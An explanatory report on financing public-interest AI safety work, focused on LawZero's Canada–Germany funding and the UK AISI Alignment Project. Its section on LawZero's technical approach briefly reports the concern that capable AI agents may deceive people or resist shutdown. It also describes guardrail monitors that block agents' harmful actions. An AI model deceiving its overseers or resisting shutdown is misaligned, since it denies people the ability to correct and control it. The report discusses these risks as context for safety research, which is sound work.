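# How public-interest AI projects are financed, and whether public money buys influence over their safety practices

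## Who pays for public-interest AI, and how a funder can influence safety

Public-interest AI projects are organisations and programmes that build, study or test artificial intelligence for a stated public benefit rather than for profit. Some are charities, some are government bodies, and a few are partnerships of governments, foundations and companies. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that does AI safety research, receives money from Canada and Germany. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models and funds safety research at other organisations. Few such projects sell anything, so they rely on grants, donations, company money, free computing time and tax exemption. Whoever provides this support may be able to influence a project's safety practice. Safety practice means what a project does to prevent harm from its AI, including how it tests, which uses it forbids,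 when it releases a model and what safety research it takes on. Public money means any government support, including taxes the government chooses not to collect.

### Why the money comes from outside

The largest cost is usually compute, the chips and machine time that developers need to train and run AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a rare view of this spending. The American company behind the Claude models filed it on 26 October 2026, before offering shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. An estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* is that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use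 of its models. Anthropic could draw on investors and on revenue, which was $16.3 billion in those six months, but a charity has neither source of money.

Not every project needs compute on that scale. A project that tests other people's models, rather than training its own, needs only access to them and a modest amount of machine time. Both kinds of project need staff, and a researcher who can test an advanced model can usually also get a job at the company that made it. The company can pay partly in shares, which a charity cannot do. Reports put Anthropic's value at listing between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

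Sales would not close the gap, because most of the people who benefit from safety work never buy anything. If a laboratory finds that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison, and the developer fixes it, the benefit goes largely to people who have never used the chatbot and whom the laboratory cannot bill. Economists call such work a public good, which markets tend to undersupply. CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026), a law firm's commentary on British AI funding, makes the same argument for shared datasets and automated laboratories, which lower costs for a whole field once somebody has built them. The model's developer has the most obvious reason to pay for a safety test, but a tester that depends on developers' fees has a reason to keep its clients happy.

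### How much public money there is

Governments do fund public-interest AI, though the sums look small beside what companies spend. The US National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) lists federal AI research and development, including defence. Adding its figures for dedicated AI research to those for AI work inside other programmes gives about $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025 and just over $2.8 billion in the President's request for 2026. The 2026 figure is only a request, and actual spending tends to be higher in fields that an administration favours. These totals are an upper limit on public-interest AI funding, since they include money for uses such as medical research, and about 30% of the 2025 estimate belongs to the National Institutes of Health. Rozen (2026), in *Feds commit $5B to AI-powered research for construction*,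 reported in July that fifteen agencies would put $5 billion into AI for scientific problems, which is also mostly for using AI rather than making it safe.

Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that the annual figure would rise to almost £400 million only by 2030, so the two figures cannot cover exactly the same items. For safety, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the Budget confirmed the sum.

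Canada set aside C$2 billion over five years from 2024–25 for computing capacity (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*). Its national AI strategy of June 2026 added more than C$2.3 billion in new spending, including C$700 million to subsidise companies' computing costs, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate models openly. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports C$50 million for this expansion, about 2% of the new spending.

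*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is about $2 billion a day, so the four companies plan to spend as much in a day and a half as the whole American request for AI research. The comparison is a little unfair, since capital spending buys warehouses as well as data centres, and the data centres serve paying customers. Anthropic's spending on compute is a closer match. On the Tom's Hardware estimate, its compute for training, research and internal use over six months cost more than the entire federal AI research estimate for 2025. AISI's extra £120 million, at roughly $1.30 to the pound, would cover a little over three days of Anthropic's total compute bill.

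On these figures, no government will outspend the companies. But a grant that is trivial compared with the cost of a data centre can still be most of a charity's income, and then its terms matter a good deal.

### The forms the money takes

A grant is money given for a stated purpose, without repayment or ownership in return. The funder can enforce the terms of the agreement, which usually require the recipient to spend the money on that purpose, report on progress and keep proper accounts. Most large funders pay in instalments and can withhold the next one if the recipient breaks a term. Some can also stop funding for broader reasons. For example, US federal rules let an agency end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, as far as the law allows. Courts can limit this power. In January 2026, Rozen reports, an appeals panel held that the Trump administration could not cut National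 Institutes of Health grant funding to universities. The Canadian government often prefers a contribution agreement, under which it pays subject to agreed conditions, requires reports and may audit the recipient. Payment also depends on Parliament approving the money.

Co-investment is when two or more funders back the same project. Each funder can normally enforce only the agreement it signed, but funders often make their own share conditional on the others', so one funder's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit announced in October 2026, is a current example. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists £100 million from the government; £100 million in compute, model credits and access from OpenAI; and up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support from Anthropic. The announcement does not specify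 when either company may stop contributing.

In a pooled fund, several donors pay in, and one body picks the projects and signs the agreements. A donor therefore has claims on the fund but usually none on the researchers, and its main sanction is to stay out of the next round. AISI's Alignment Project works this way. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports £27 million for some 60 projects, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI.

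Governments can also buy shares in companies, though not in charities, which have none. Shares give an investor votes and some information by law, and the investor can negotiate for more, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale. It generally cannot ask for its money back, but it can sell its shares or decline to invest again. Britain invests through the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs domestic AI firms. HM Treasury promised £60 million more for direct investment and another £60 million for buying research and development, whereas Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports £140 million for the unit in the Budget itself.

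In procurement, the government is a customer, so it can insist on what the contract specifies, including safety tests, and refuse to pay for work that falls short. American federal contracts also normally let the government end the deal for its own convenience if it pays for work already done. A contract's headline value can therefore exceed what the government has to pay. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* notes that, by the time of Brookings' 2024 review, agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts with a potential value of $4.6 billion. Sellers can also set terms, including limits like those at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

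Projects can receive free compute as time on a public machine or as credits that a company accepts in place of payment. Governments may also subsidise the cost of compute, as Canada does through the AI Compute Access Fund described in the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). The recipient may run only what the provider's terms of use allow, and a provider can suspend an account far faster than a ministry can cancel a grant. Credits cannot be spent on wages, and they may cost the giver much less than their face value. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If the Biosecurity Lab's credits count at list price, £100 million of them might therefore cost about £15 million to honour. The true cost is probably higher, because Anthropic reports more demand than it has compute to meet, and a free query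 can displace a paid one.

Tax exemption gives a charity public money indirectly, by letting it keep income that the state would otherwise tax. In many countries, donors can also deduct their gifts. The conditions come from general law, not from a bargain with the recipient. An American charity must serve a charitable purpose, and it may not pass its surplus to insiders or campaign for candidates, but none of these rules is about AI safety. The tax authority can revoke the exemption of a charity that breaks them, and the charity can challenge the decision in court.

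### Five channels of influence

Legal rights are only part of how a funder can influence safety. A hypothetical example is a small charity that tests chatbots for dangerous advice, and the people who pay for it.

The broadest channel is selection, the choice of whom and what to fund. For example, a ministry might fund the charity's tests of medical advice but reject its proposal on military uses. The ministry has given the charity no instructions, and the researchers may hold the same opinions as before, but the public gets only the medical tests. The effect of selection therefore depends greatly on who chooses. Scientific American describes a proposed American rule that would have political appointees choose research proposals instead of peer reviewers.

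Written conditions are easier to see. The ministry's agreement, for example, requires the charity to publish every result within ninety days. If the parties release the agreement, outsiders can check whether the charity complies. A seat in governance lets a funder influence decisions that no agreement covers. For example, a company that donates to the charity has a nominee on the charity's board, and she argues for delaying a critical report until after a product launch. Even if she loses the vote, she has taken part in the discussion and learned about the report before the public did.

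A funder can threaten to withdraw its money without having a contract clause or a board seat. For example, an official might phone the director a week after the report appears and mention that next year's grant is under review. The strength of the threat depends on whether the charity could find the money elsewhere, and a firm multi-year agreement weakens it somewhat.

A recipient who hopes for renewal may also restrain itself. For example, a director might drop a planned test of the donor's newest model because the grant runs out in the spring. The donor may never learn of the decision, and might have welcomed the test. Because no one made a demand, there is probably no record of one, so this channel of influence is the hardest to prove, though it is the easiest to suspect.

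A funder's influence can improve safety as well as weaken it. The ninety-day rule, for example, is a form of influence that most people outside the charity would welcome.

### Dependence and capture

A recipient depends on a funder if it could not replace the funder's money in time after losing it. A funder's share of the recipient's income can be a misleading measure of dependence because it leaves out how long the recipient has to find a replacement. Suppose that a charity spends £10 million a year, takes £6 million of it from one ministry and has £9 million in reserve. It could cover the loss for eighteen months while it looked for another funder. A different charity takes only £2 million of its £10 million from a company, but in the form of access to a model that nobody else can supply, so its testing would stop as soon as the company withdrew that access.

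Capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public comes to favour the interests of those who fund it or those it oversees. Economists have long used the word for regulators that came to protect the industries they oversaw. Capture can happen without payment, because officials may come to share the views of a company they rely on for information or hope to work for.

A project can depend on a funder without being captured by it. A research institute that relies on one foundation's unrestricted gifts would close without them, but it isn't captured if the foundation asks for nothing and the institute doesn't change its work to please it. Capture can also happen when a funder provides little money. A testing body might get 2% of its income from an AI company and still soften its findings because its staff want early access to the company's next model.

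The AI Biosecurity Lab could well become dependent on the two companies that are providing up to two thirds of its announced backing in kind. Google DeepMind has said it will also look to provide access to its models, which might give the lab an alternative. Capture seems a smaller worry for now, since the lab's initial work is on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. It would be a bigger worry if the lab had to judge OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

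### Four questions for each case

Judging whether a funder influences a recipient's safety practices, or only pays for its work, requires knowing what share of the recipient's income the funder provides, what the funding terms require on safety, what changed afterwards, and whether anyone can show that the money caused the change.

Even a funder's share of the money is hard to establish, because announcements tend to add together five-year pledges, credits valued at list price and money already in the bank. Press releases are also unreliable evidence of the funding terms. A minister may call a project safe and responsible at its launch when the agreement has no safety clause, or the agreement may have one that neither side has published. What the funder asked for, what the contract required and what the recipient then did each need separate evidence. A claim that the recipient changed its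 practices has to identify a dated event, such as a test it had not run before or a release it postponed.

Most claims of influence are weakest on causation, partly because funders choose whom they fund. A ministry that cares about safety will choose careful applicants, so its recipients will look careful even if the money changed nothing about how they work. A change that follows a grant is also weak evidence, since a new law or a rival's accident may explain it. The evidence would be stronger if a recipient signed a term requiring something it had resisted and soon complied, or if a similar project without the money behaved differently. Such comparisons are rare because few projects of this kind exist, and an organisation that never got its grant may not have survived long enough to be compared.

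## LawZero and the money from Canada and Germany

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that wants to build an AI system safe enough to supervise other AI systems. Its founder is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. It has disclosed private donations of about a sixth of that amount, so the two governments could soon supply most of its income.

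### From private donors to two governments

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, dates the project to the spring of 2024. Bengio had been the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, but they had carried on. LawZero became a legal entity in May 2025 and launched in June with 15 researchers and nearly US$30 million. Waters (2025), in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, names four of the donors: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, a charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI; and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Most of them had funded work on AI risk before, so they were backing someone who already shared their concerns.

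Bengio expected the launch money to cover about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). At that rate, LawZero would spend roughly US$20 million a year and use up the launch money around December 2026. Bengio was already mentioning governments as possible backers at the launch. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. It did not disclose the amount, but Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million in total.

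Canada and Germany announced a partnership on digital technology in December 2025. On 14 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a joint declaration of intent on AI alongside the Munich Security Conference. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists the declaration's main subjects as secure compute, research and its commercial use, and training. It describes LawZero's work as a "potential area for future cooperation". Such declarations are usually not binding, and the official summary does not mention any money for LawZero.

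Five days later, at an event in New Delhi, Solomon announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". LawZero was starting a campaign to grow to more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much it wanted from the government (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). By July it had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he wanted federal support partly for growth and compute. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the American chip designer NVIDIA.

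The two ministers announced the commitment in September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. At the rate of spending Bengio had first expected, the launch money would have run out about three months later. The Gates grant had extended that time somewhat, but the staff had nearly tripled, which had probably shortened it again.

Neither government mentioned a competition in these announcements. An open call might have drawn proposals from groups that test existing models or try to make AI agents safer. The ministers chose a founder they already knew, and that choice is the clearest influence they have had so far. Canada alone is putting C$150 million of new money into one unproven technique. That is three times the C$50 million that its national AI strategy gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates the models people already use.

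### The technical bet

Companies first train a chatbot to predict what people write, then reward it for answers that users like and increasingly for finishing tasks on its own. Researchers call a system agentic if it pursues a goal through a series of actions. Bengio worries that a capable agent may deceive people or resist shutdown when that helps it reach its goal. His alternative, Scientist AI, should have no goals to protect. LawZero wants it to answer questions with probabilities and to separate what is true from what people claim. Patriquin describes a model that learns from demonstrably true and false statements. A chatbot that reads a thousand web pages claiming that the earth is flat learns that people write such sentences, but Scientist AI should still learn that the claim is false.

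Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail, a use that SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) described at the launch. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. For example, an agent in a hospital's computer system might try to delete a folder of old records. If Scientist AI puts the chance of harm at 4% and the hospital's limit is 1%, the software blocks the deletion. LawZero is betting that a system without goals of its own can understand an agent well enough to catch its harmful actions. The system would need nearly as much expertise as the agent in, say, computer security, and its estimates would have to hold up for actions unlike any in its training. A lower threshold would prevent more harm but also block more useful work. LawZero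 plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so the governments committed themselves before there was a product to test.

### Two sums and one headline

The C$300 million combines C$150 million from Canada with €100 million from Germany (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). TVN24, in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, converts the German part to more than C$160 million, which brings the total above C$310 million.

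The headline figure would be exact at C$1.50 to the euro, but TVN24's conversion implies more than C$1.60. Officials may have rounded down, used a cautious rate for planning, or capped the joint amount at C$300 million. Neither minister explained the difference in the announcement. If the German promise is fixed in euros, LawZero carries some currency risk on its Canadian spending, because each five-cent change in the exchange rate changes the value of €100 million by C$5 million.

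The words "up to" matter more than the missing C$10 million. LawZero used them in its announcement, but BetaKit reported that LawZero "has secured" the full sum. An upper limit lets a government pay less if the work costs less, the recipient misses a target or a legislature cuts the budget. LawZero gave no start date, end date or schedule of instalments, and it did not report receiving any of the money. EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* reported on 4 November that Solomon's autumn visit to Berlin had brought no new funding terms or deadlines. Going by these announcements, LawZero may have received nothing so far.

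Public money would make up about 86% of LawZero's known funding. The two governments account for C$300 million, and the US$35 million of private money is worth about C$48 million at C$1.37 to the US dollar, roughly the rate when LawZero launched. Converting the German money at TVN24's rate raises the public share to 87%. Each government would provide a little over two fifths of the total.

This calculation leaves out NVIDIA's computing resources and any private gifts since August 2025. They are unlikely to change the result much, since LawZero would need about C$250 million more from private sources to bring the public share down to half. But the calculation combines money that donors have given or pledged with money that governments have only promised. If the governments pay slowly, LawZero may remain a mostly privately funded charity for some time.

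### What the governments asked for in public

In its September release, LawZero (2026) said the money would pay for a larger international research team, computing infrastructure and a new office in Berlin. The computing will run on dedicated machines in Canada, which LawZero is setting up with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C.

The Canadian machines and the Berlin office are the closest things to visible conditions on the funding, since each benefits one funder's own country. But LawZero presented both as its own plans. As a Montreal laboratory, it might well have rented Canadian machines without being asked. The Berlin office is harder to explain without the German money, though LawZero may have offered it before Germany asked.

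The ministers also had their own aims. Solomon wanted Canada to build the next generation of AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of good jobs and domestic capacity. Wildberger emphasized technological sovereignty, roughly the ability to build and run important technology without a foreign supplier's permission. He told the Montreal audience that the alliance was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Estado de Minas' *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026) reports that he also wanted to turn research into trustworthy products.

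Nobody has defined "Canadian terms". The phrase could refer to Canadian privacy law or Canadian ownership of the results, or it could have no legal meaning. Sovereignty is also incomplete here, because one of LawZero's compute donors is American.

Safety and sovereignty could also conflict if Scientist AI works. The safest course might be to give the guardrail to every developer, including American and Chinese ones, and LawZero describes its mission as a global public good. A minister who wants an advantage for domestic industry might prefer that Canadian and German firms get it first. The outcome would depend largely on who owns the intellectual property and who may license it.

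When LawZero and the ministers announced the money, they disclosed no terms on intellectual property, safety milestones, publication of results, military use or termination, though the agreements may cover all of these. Canadian departments have to publish basic details of grants and contributions above C$25,000, usually within a month of the end of the quarter in which they sign. These entries list the recipient, amount, dates and purpose, but rarely the clauses. The German federal budget might show the spending as its own line or as part of a larger one, but the detailed terms would be in the ministry's own agreement. Until somebody produces those clauses, nobody can use them to support a claim that public money made LawZero safer or less safe.

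### How a Canadian contribution agreement works

Solomon called the Canadian money an investment, a word governments use for almost any spending. The Canadian government usually makes large payments to non-profits through contribution agreements, which, unlike federal grants, normally require recipients to account for how they spend the money.

The agreement is based on a description of the work and a budget. The department pays only the costs that the agreement lists as eligible, which for a research project would typically include salaries, equipment, computing time and some overheads. It may reimburse the recipient's claims or advance money based on a forecast of costs, and it often holds back part of the total until it has accepted the final report.

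Suppose LawZero received an advance of C$5 million for one quarter, then spent C$4.8 million on salaries and compute and the other C$200,000 on a fundraising campaign that the budget did not cover. The department would treat the C$200,000 as an overpayment. It could deduct it from the next instalment or demand it back as a debt to the Crown.

The recipient also sends regular reports on its finances and progress, and keeps its records for auditors. If the recipient breaks the agreement, gives false information or becomes insolvent, the department can usually suspend payment, end the agreement and recover some of the money. Parliament votes the money each year, so a later government could also reduce a multi-year promise even if LawZero had done nothing wrong.

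Germany's share would come under German rules, which are broadly similar. A ministry that funds an outside project usually restricts the money to an approved purpose, requires the recipient to show how it spent the money, and can reclaim anything misspent. LawZero may therefore have to account for its spending to both governments. If both help to pay for the same machines, it will also have to show that it has not charged them both for the same expense.

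All this protects money better than it protects safety. An auditor can establish that LawZero bought the computing time it claimed for, but has no reason to check whether Scientist AI's estimates of harm are accurate unless the description of the work requires them to be. Ottawa could add such a requirement. For example, it could release the second year's money only after an outside laboratory had found that the guardrail blocked 95% of harmful actions and let most harmless ones through in a test LawZero had never seen.

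That would be a real condition on safety practice, but researchers who need to pass a test by March tend to focus on passing it, and nobody yet knows which test best predicts whether a guardrail will hold against a much more capable agent. Requiring LawZero to publish its failures might be more useful than requiring it to succeed.

### The board, and the claim of insulation

LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures" (quoted in BetaKit). Whether it is insulated depends partly on who can overrule its managers.

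LawZero (2026) announced its board on 15 January, a month before the declaration in Munich. The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The other directors it named were Bengio; Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the AI institute in Montreal where LawZero began; and John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, had joined one of the two bodies by September, but LawZero did not specify which.

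The board and council oversee strategy and are supposed to keep LawZero to its mission. Their priorities for the year included fundraising and compute. LawZero listed nobody as a representative of Canada or Germany, so neither government appears to have a seat. Contribution agreements can give officials a role in other ways, such as a place on a project committee, but LawZero has not announced any such role.

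It is less clear who appoints the directors. An executive search firm, a consultancy for non-profits and a law firm helped to recruit the first group. The members of a Canadian non-profit normally elect its board, and they may be a large association or just a few people, including the directors themselves. LawZero did not identify its members when it announced the appointments. The board's distance from governments also does not make it independent of the founder. Bengio founded Mila, which Pisano runs and which houses LawZero's office, so two of the first six directors came from his immediate circle.

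LawZero's non-profit status gives it some protection from market pressure, because it has no shareholders who could demand a dividend or force a sale. Ramadori told Patriquin that he would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, which the head of an ordinary start-up would struggle to tell investors.

But the form does not stop LawZero from having customers, and its staff are already working on products to sell. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, has suggested building its methods into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. A company that pays for a guardrail will probably want few interruptions, and might ask for a higher threshold than LawZero thinks safe. If these sales became a large part of LawZero's income, refusing such a request would be expensive.

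The non-profit form protects LawZero much less against government pressure. A charity can refuse a minister's request, but the minister can then decline to renew its funding. No one has announced how long the C$300 million should last. If it were spread over five years, the governments would pay an average of C$60 million a year. To replace even one year of that, LawZero would have to raise more than the C$48 million that private donors had contributed in total by August 2025. A sudden loss of public money could do more damage if LawZero has signed a long contract for dedicated machines.

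Having two funders makes LawZero slightly less dependent on either. If Canada withdrew, Germany's money could keep a smaller laboratory going, unless Germany had made its share conditional on Canada's. The ministers also depend somewhat on LawZero, because they have tied themselves to it. Solomon has appeared in public with Bengio and presented LawZero as part of Canada's answer to the risks of AI, so he would find it awkward to abandon the project.

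LawZero might also censor itself, for example by delaying a test result that would embarrass Cohere, which Solomon has praised alongside LawZero. No such case is publicly known, and LawZero may be able to publish such a result. Its legal form would not determine whether it did, and a written right to publish without approval would help more.

Not all of the funders' admirers want LawZero to be insulated from government. Be Giant praised its work as AI "answerable to public institutions", which is nearly the opposite of what LawZero claims. The two descriptions are compatible if "answerable" means that LawZero publishes its accounts and results, and "insulated" means that no minister can suppress its findings.

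The public record shows little change in LawZero's safety practice following the government funding. Scientist AI and the plan to use it as a guardrail date from the launch in June 2025, eight months before Ottawa's letter of intent. Patriquin found staff developing products in July 2026, after that letter but before the commitment, so Wildberger's wish for products may have encouraged them or just matched what they already intended. The governments have plainly affected the laboratory's planned size and perhaps where it works.

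### Objections to the investment

Public critics have objected more to the fears behind the project than to the grant. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, sat on the same Montreal panel as the two ministers. CityNews reports that he attacked people who put a figure such as 10% on the chance of human extinction, arguing that such numbers are based on feeling rather than calculation. He did not object to the money for LawZero, and Cohere might become its partner.

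Gomez has a point about the numbers, since no one has observed a set of civilisations with advanced AI from which to work out a rate. But the case for a guardrail does not depend on them. An agent can do harm well short of extinction by leaking patients' records or breaking into another company's computers, and LawZero cited recent incidents in which AI systems had crossed safety boundaries. Solomon could support the project without having an answer to whether AI was an existential risk, and he avoided answering directly when an interviewer asked him.

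Scale is a more serious difficulty. C$300 million is about US$219 million, or what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every four and a half days in the first half of 2026. LawZero says it does not have to build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT for now. A guardrail could be smaller than the system it monitors, and the money buys something narrower than the nationalised model that some Canadians have proposed, though how much narrower is uncertain. If judging an agent's actions takes nearly as much knowledge as the agent has, the guardrail's cost will rise with the agent's, and C$300 million will not pay for much.

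A finance ministry might also ask why taxpayers should pay. One market research firm cited by Patriquin expects sales of products that manage AI trust, risk and security to reach US$21 billion by 2035. If that forecast is roughly right, private investors should be willing to fund a good guardrail. But they would probably want sales sooner than basic research can deliver them, and they could keep the method secret or sell the company to one of the developers it was supposed to check. Public funding avoids these problems only if the agreements keep the results open and the laboratory independent.

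The governments have also concentrated a large sum on one idea and one scientist. Bengio's reputation helped LawZero raise money, and he would be hard to replace. The argument for accepting this risk is that the big companies earn their money from agents and have little reason to develop an alternative without goals, so a government that wants one may have to pay for it. That is a reasonable argument for funding Scientist AI, but not for giving it three times as much new Canadian money as the institute that could test whether it works.

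## The UK's Alignment Project, a government fund with AI company money in it

The Alignment Project pays researchers outside the large AI companies to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the fund in July 2025 and announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. One was Scientist AI, from Bengio's laboratory LawZero, which won this British-led funding seven months before Canada and Germany made their much larger promise. AISI also examines AI companies' models before release, and two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, back the fund.

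### Who paid what

AISI launched the fund with just over £15 million, or about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical alignment work in all of 2024. The first backers included two British public research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Others were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders joined in February 2026. The new money, £12 million, brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

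OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant (OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). OpenAI's contribution is about 21% of the fund's £27 million total and nearly half of what arrived in February. Its share may be slightly lower, because AISI describes the total as "over" £27 million and some of the people who ran the fund put it at £30 million, which would make OpenAI's share 19%.

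Canada contributed C$1 million, about 3% of the opening total, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The launch and expansion announcements give no amounts for Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS or the British government. AWS and Anthropic provided some of their support as computing, and the announcements do not specify whether the £27 million includes it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most of the fund is public money. If Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS had given £8 million between them, companies would have supplied about half.

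### From 800 applications to 60 projects

AISI invited proposals on two questions. One was how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, for example with a monitor that blocks an agent from switching off a security system. The other was how to design systems that never attempt such actions.

Applicants had six weeks to send an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria. A proposal had to be relevant to the fund's priorities, feasible within its time and budget, and more than a small step beyond existing work. It also had to be "actionable", meaning it would produce something other people could use, and its team had to look able to deliver. Proposals had to meet all five criteria, so a strong idea from a team with no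 research record would probably have failed.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and assigned each team one of its own researchers as a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping the team improve its plan and budget. At this stage, the sponsor could influence the research without any written condition by suggesting a different experiment. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

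The board funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications but well over half of the shortlist. Most applicants were therefore eliminated in the first round, when AISI's research sponsors reviewed about 1,200 words from each.

The winners work in different fields. LawZero is building a system that tracks where web data comes from and how far to trust it, with one component proposing hypotheses and another checking them. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

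### What the grantees agree to

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the £27 million was all for these 60 projects, the average grant is £450,000. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its agreed milestones. A team with an average grant for one year would spend £37,500 in its first month and then claim it back, which is easier for a university than for a small charity. In exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance.

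Grantees can ask for computing time on AWS and other services, and they typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor. If a team cannot finish its project, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back. Companies can apply too, but they may have to give investors in the coalition a stake in return.

Recipients own what they produce but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If the Stanford method works, Stanford could still sell it, but the fund could presumably let any AI developer use it without paying. That would help a good safety technique spread. It might also give OpenAI access to £27 million of research for £5.6 million, although a rival that had given nothing could receive the same licence.

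AISI was vaguer about publication. It told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of the money, and that they should check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Some checks are reasonable, since a paper on how to defeat a monitor could help an attacker. But a funder with a right to review papers could also use that right to delay an embarrassing one. The individual agreements would show how many grantees have given a funder this right, and whether any of those funders is a company.

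### OpenAI's statement about selection

OpenAI wrote that its money did not "influence the existing process" and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could afford. The dates support this, since AISI had planned to give applicants its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's grant. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 more projects.

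The fund's rules, however, allow a backer to do more than this. UK AISI told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI's statement therefore describes its own conduct, not a limit in the rules. It also leaves open who chose the additional projects. If AISI had already ranked the approved proposals, the money would have gone to the next ones on the list, but neither organisation described such a ranking when it announced the grant.

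At least one backer seems to have paid for projects from its own country. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced that two projects by its researchers had received money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme as part of the Alignment Project. AISI also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months across the coalition. So the Alignment Project works partly as a shared application process, through which some backers can fund the proposals that suit them, rather than as a strictly pooled fund.

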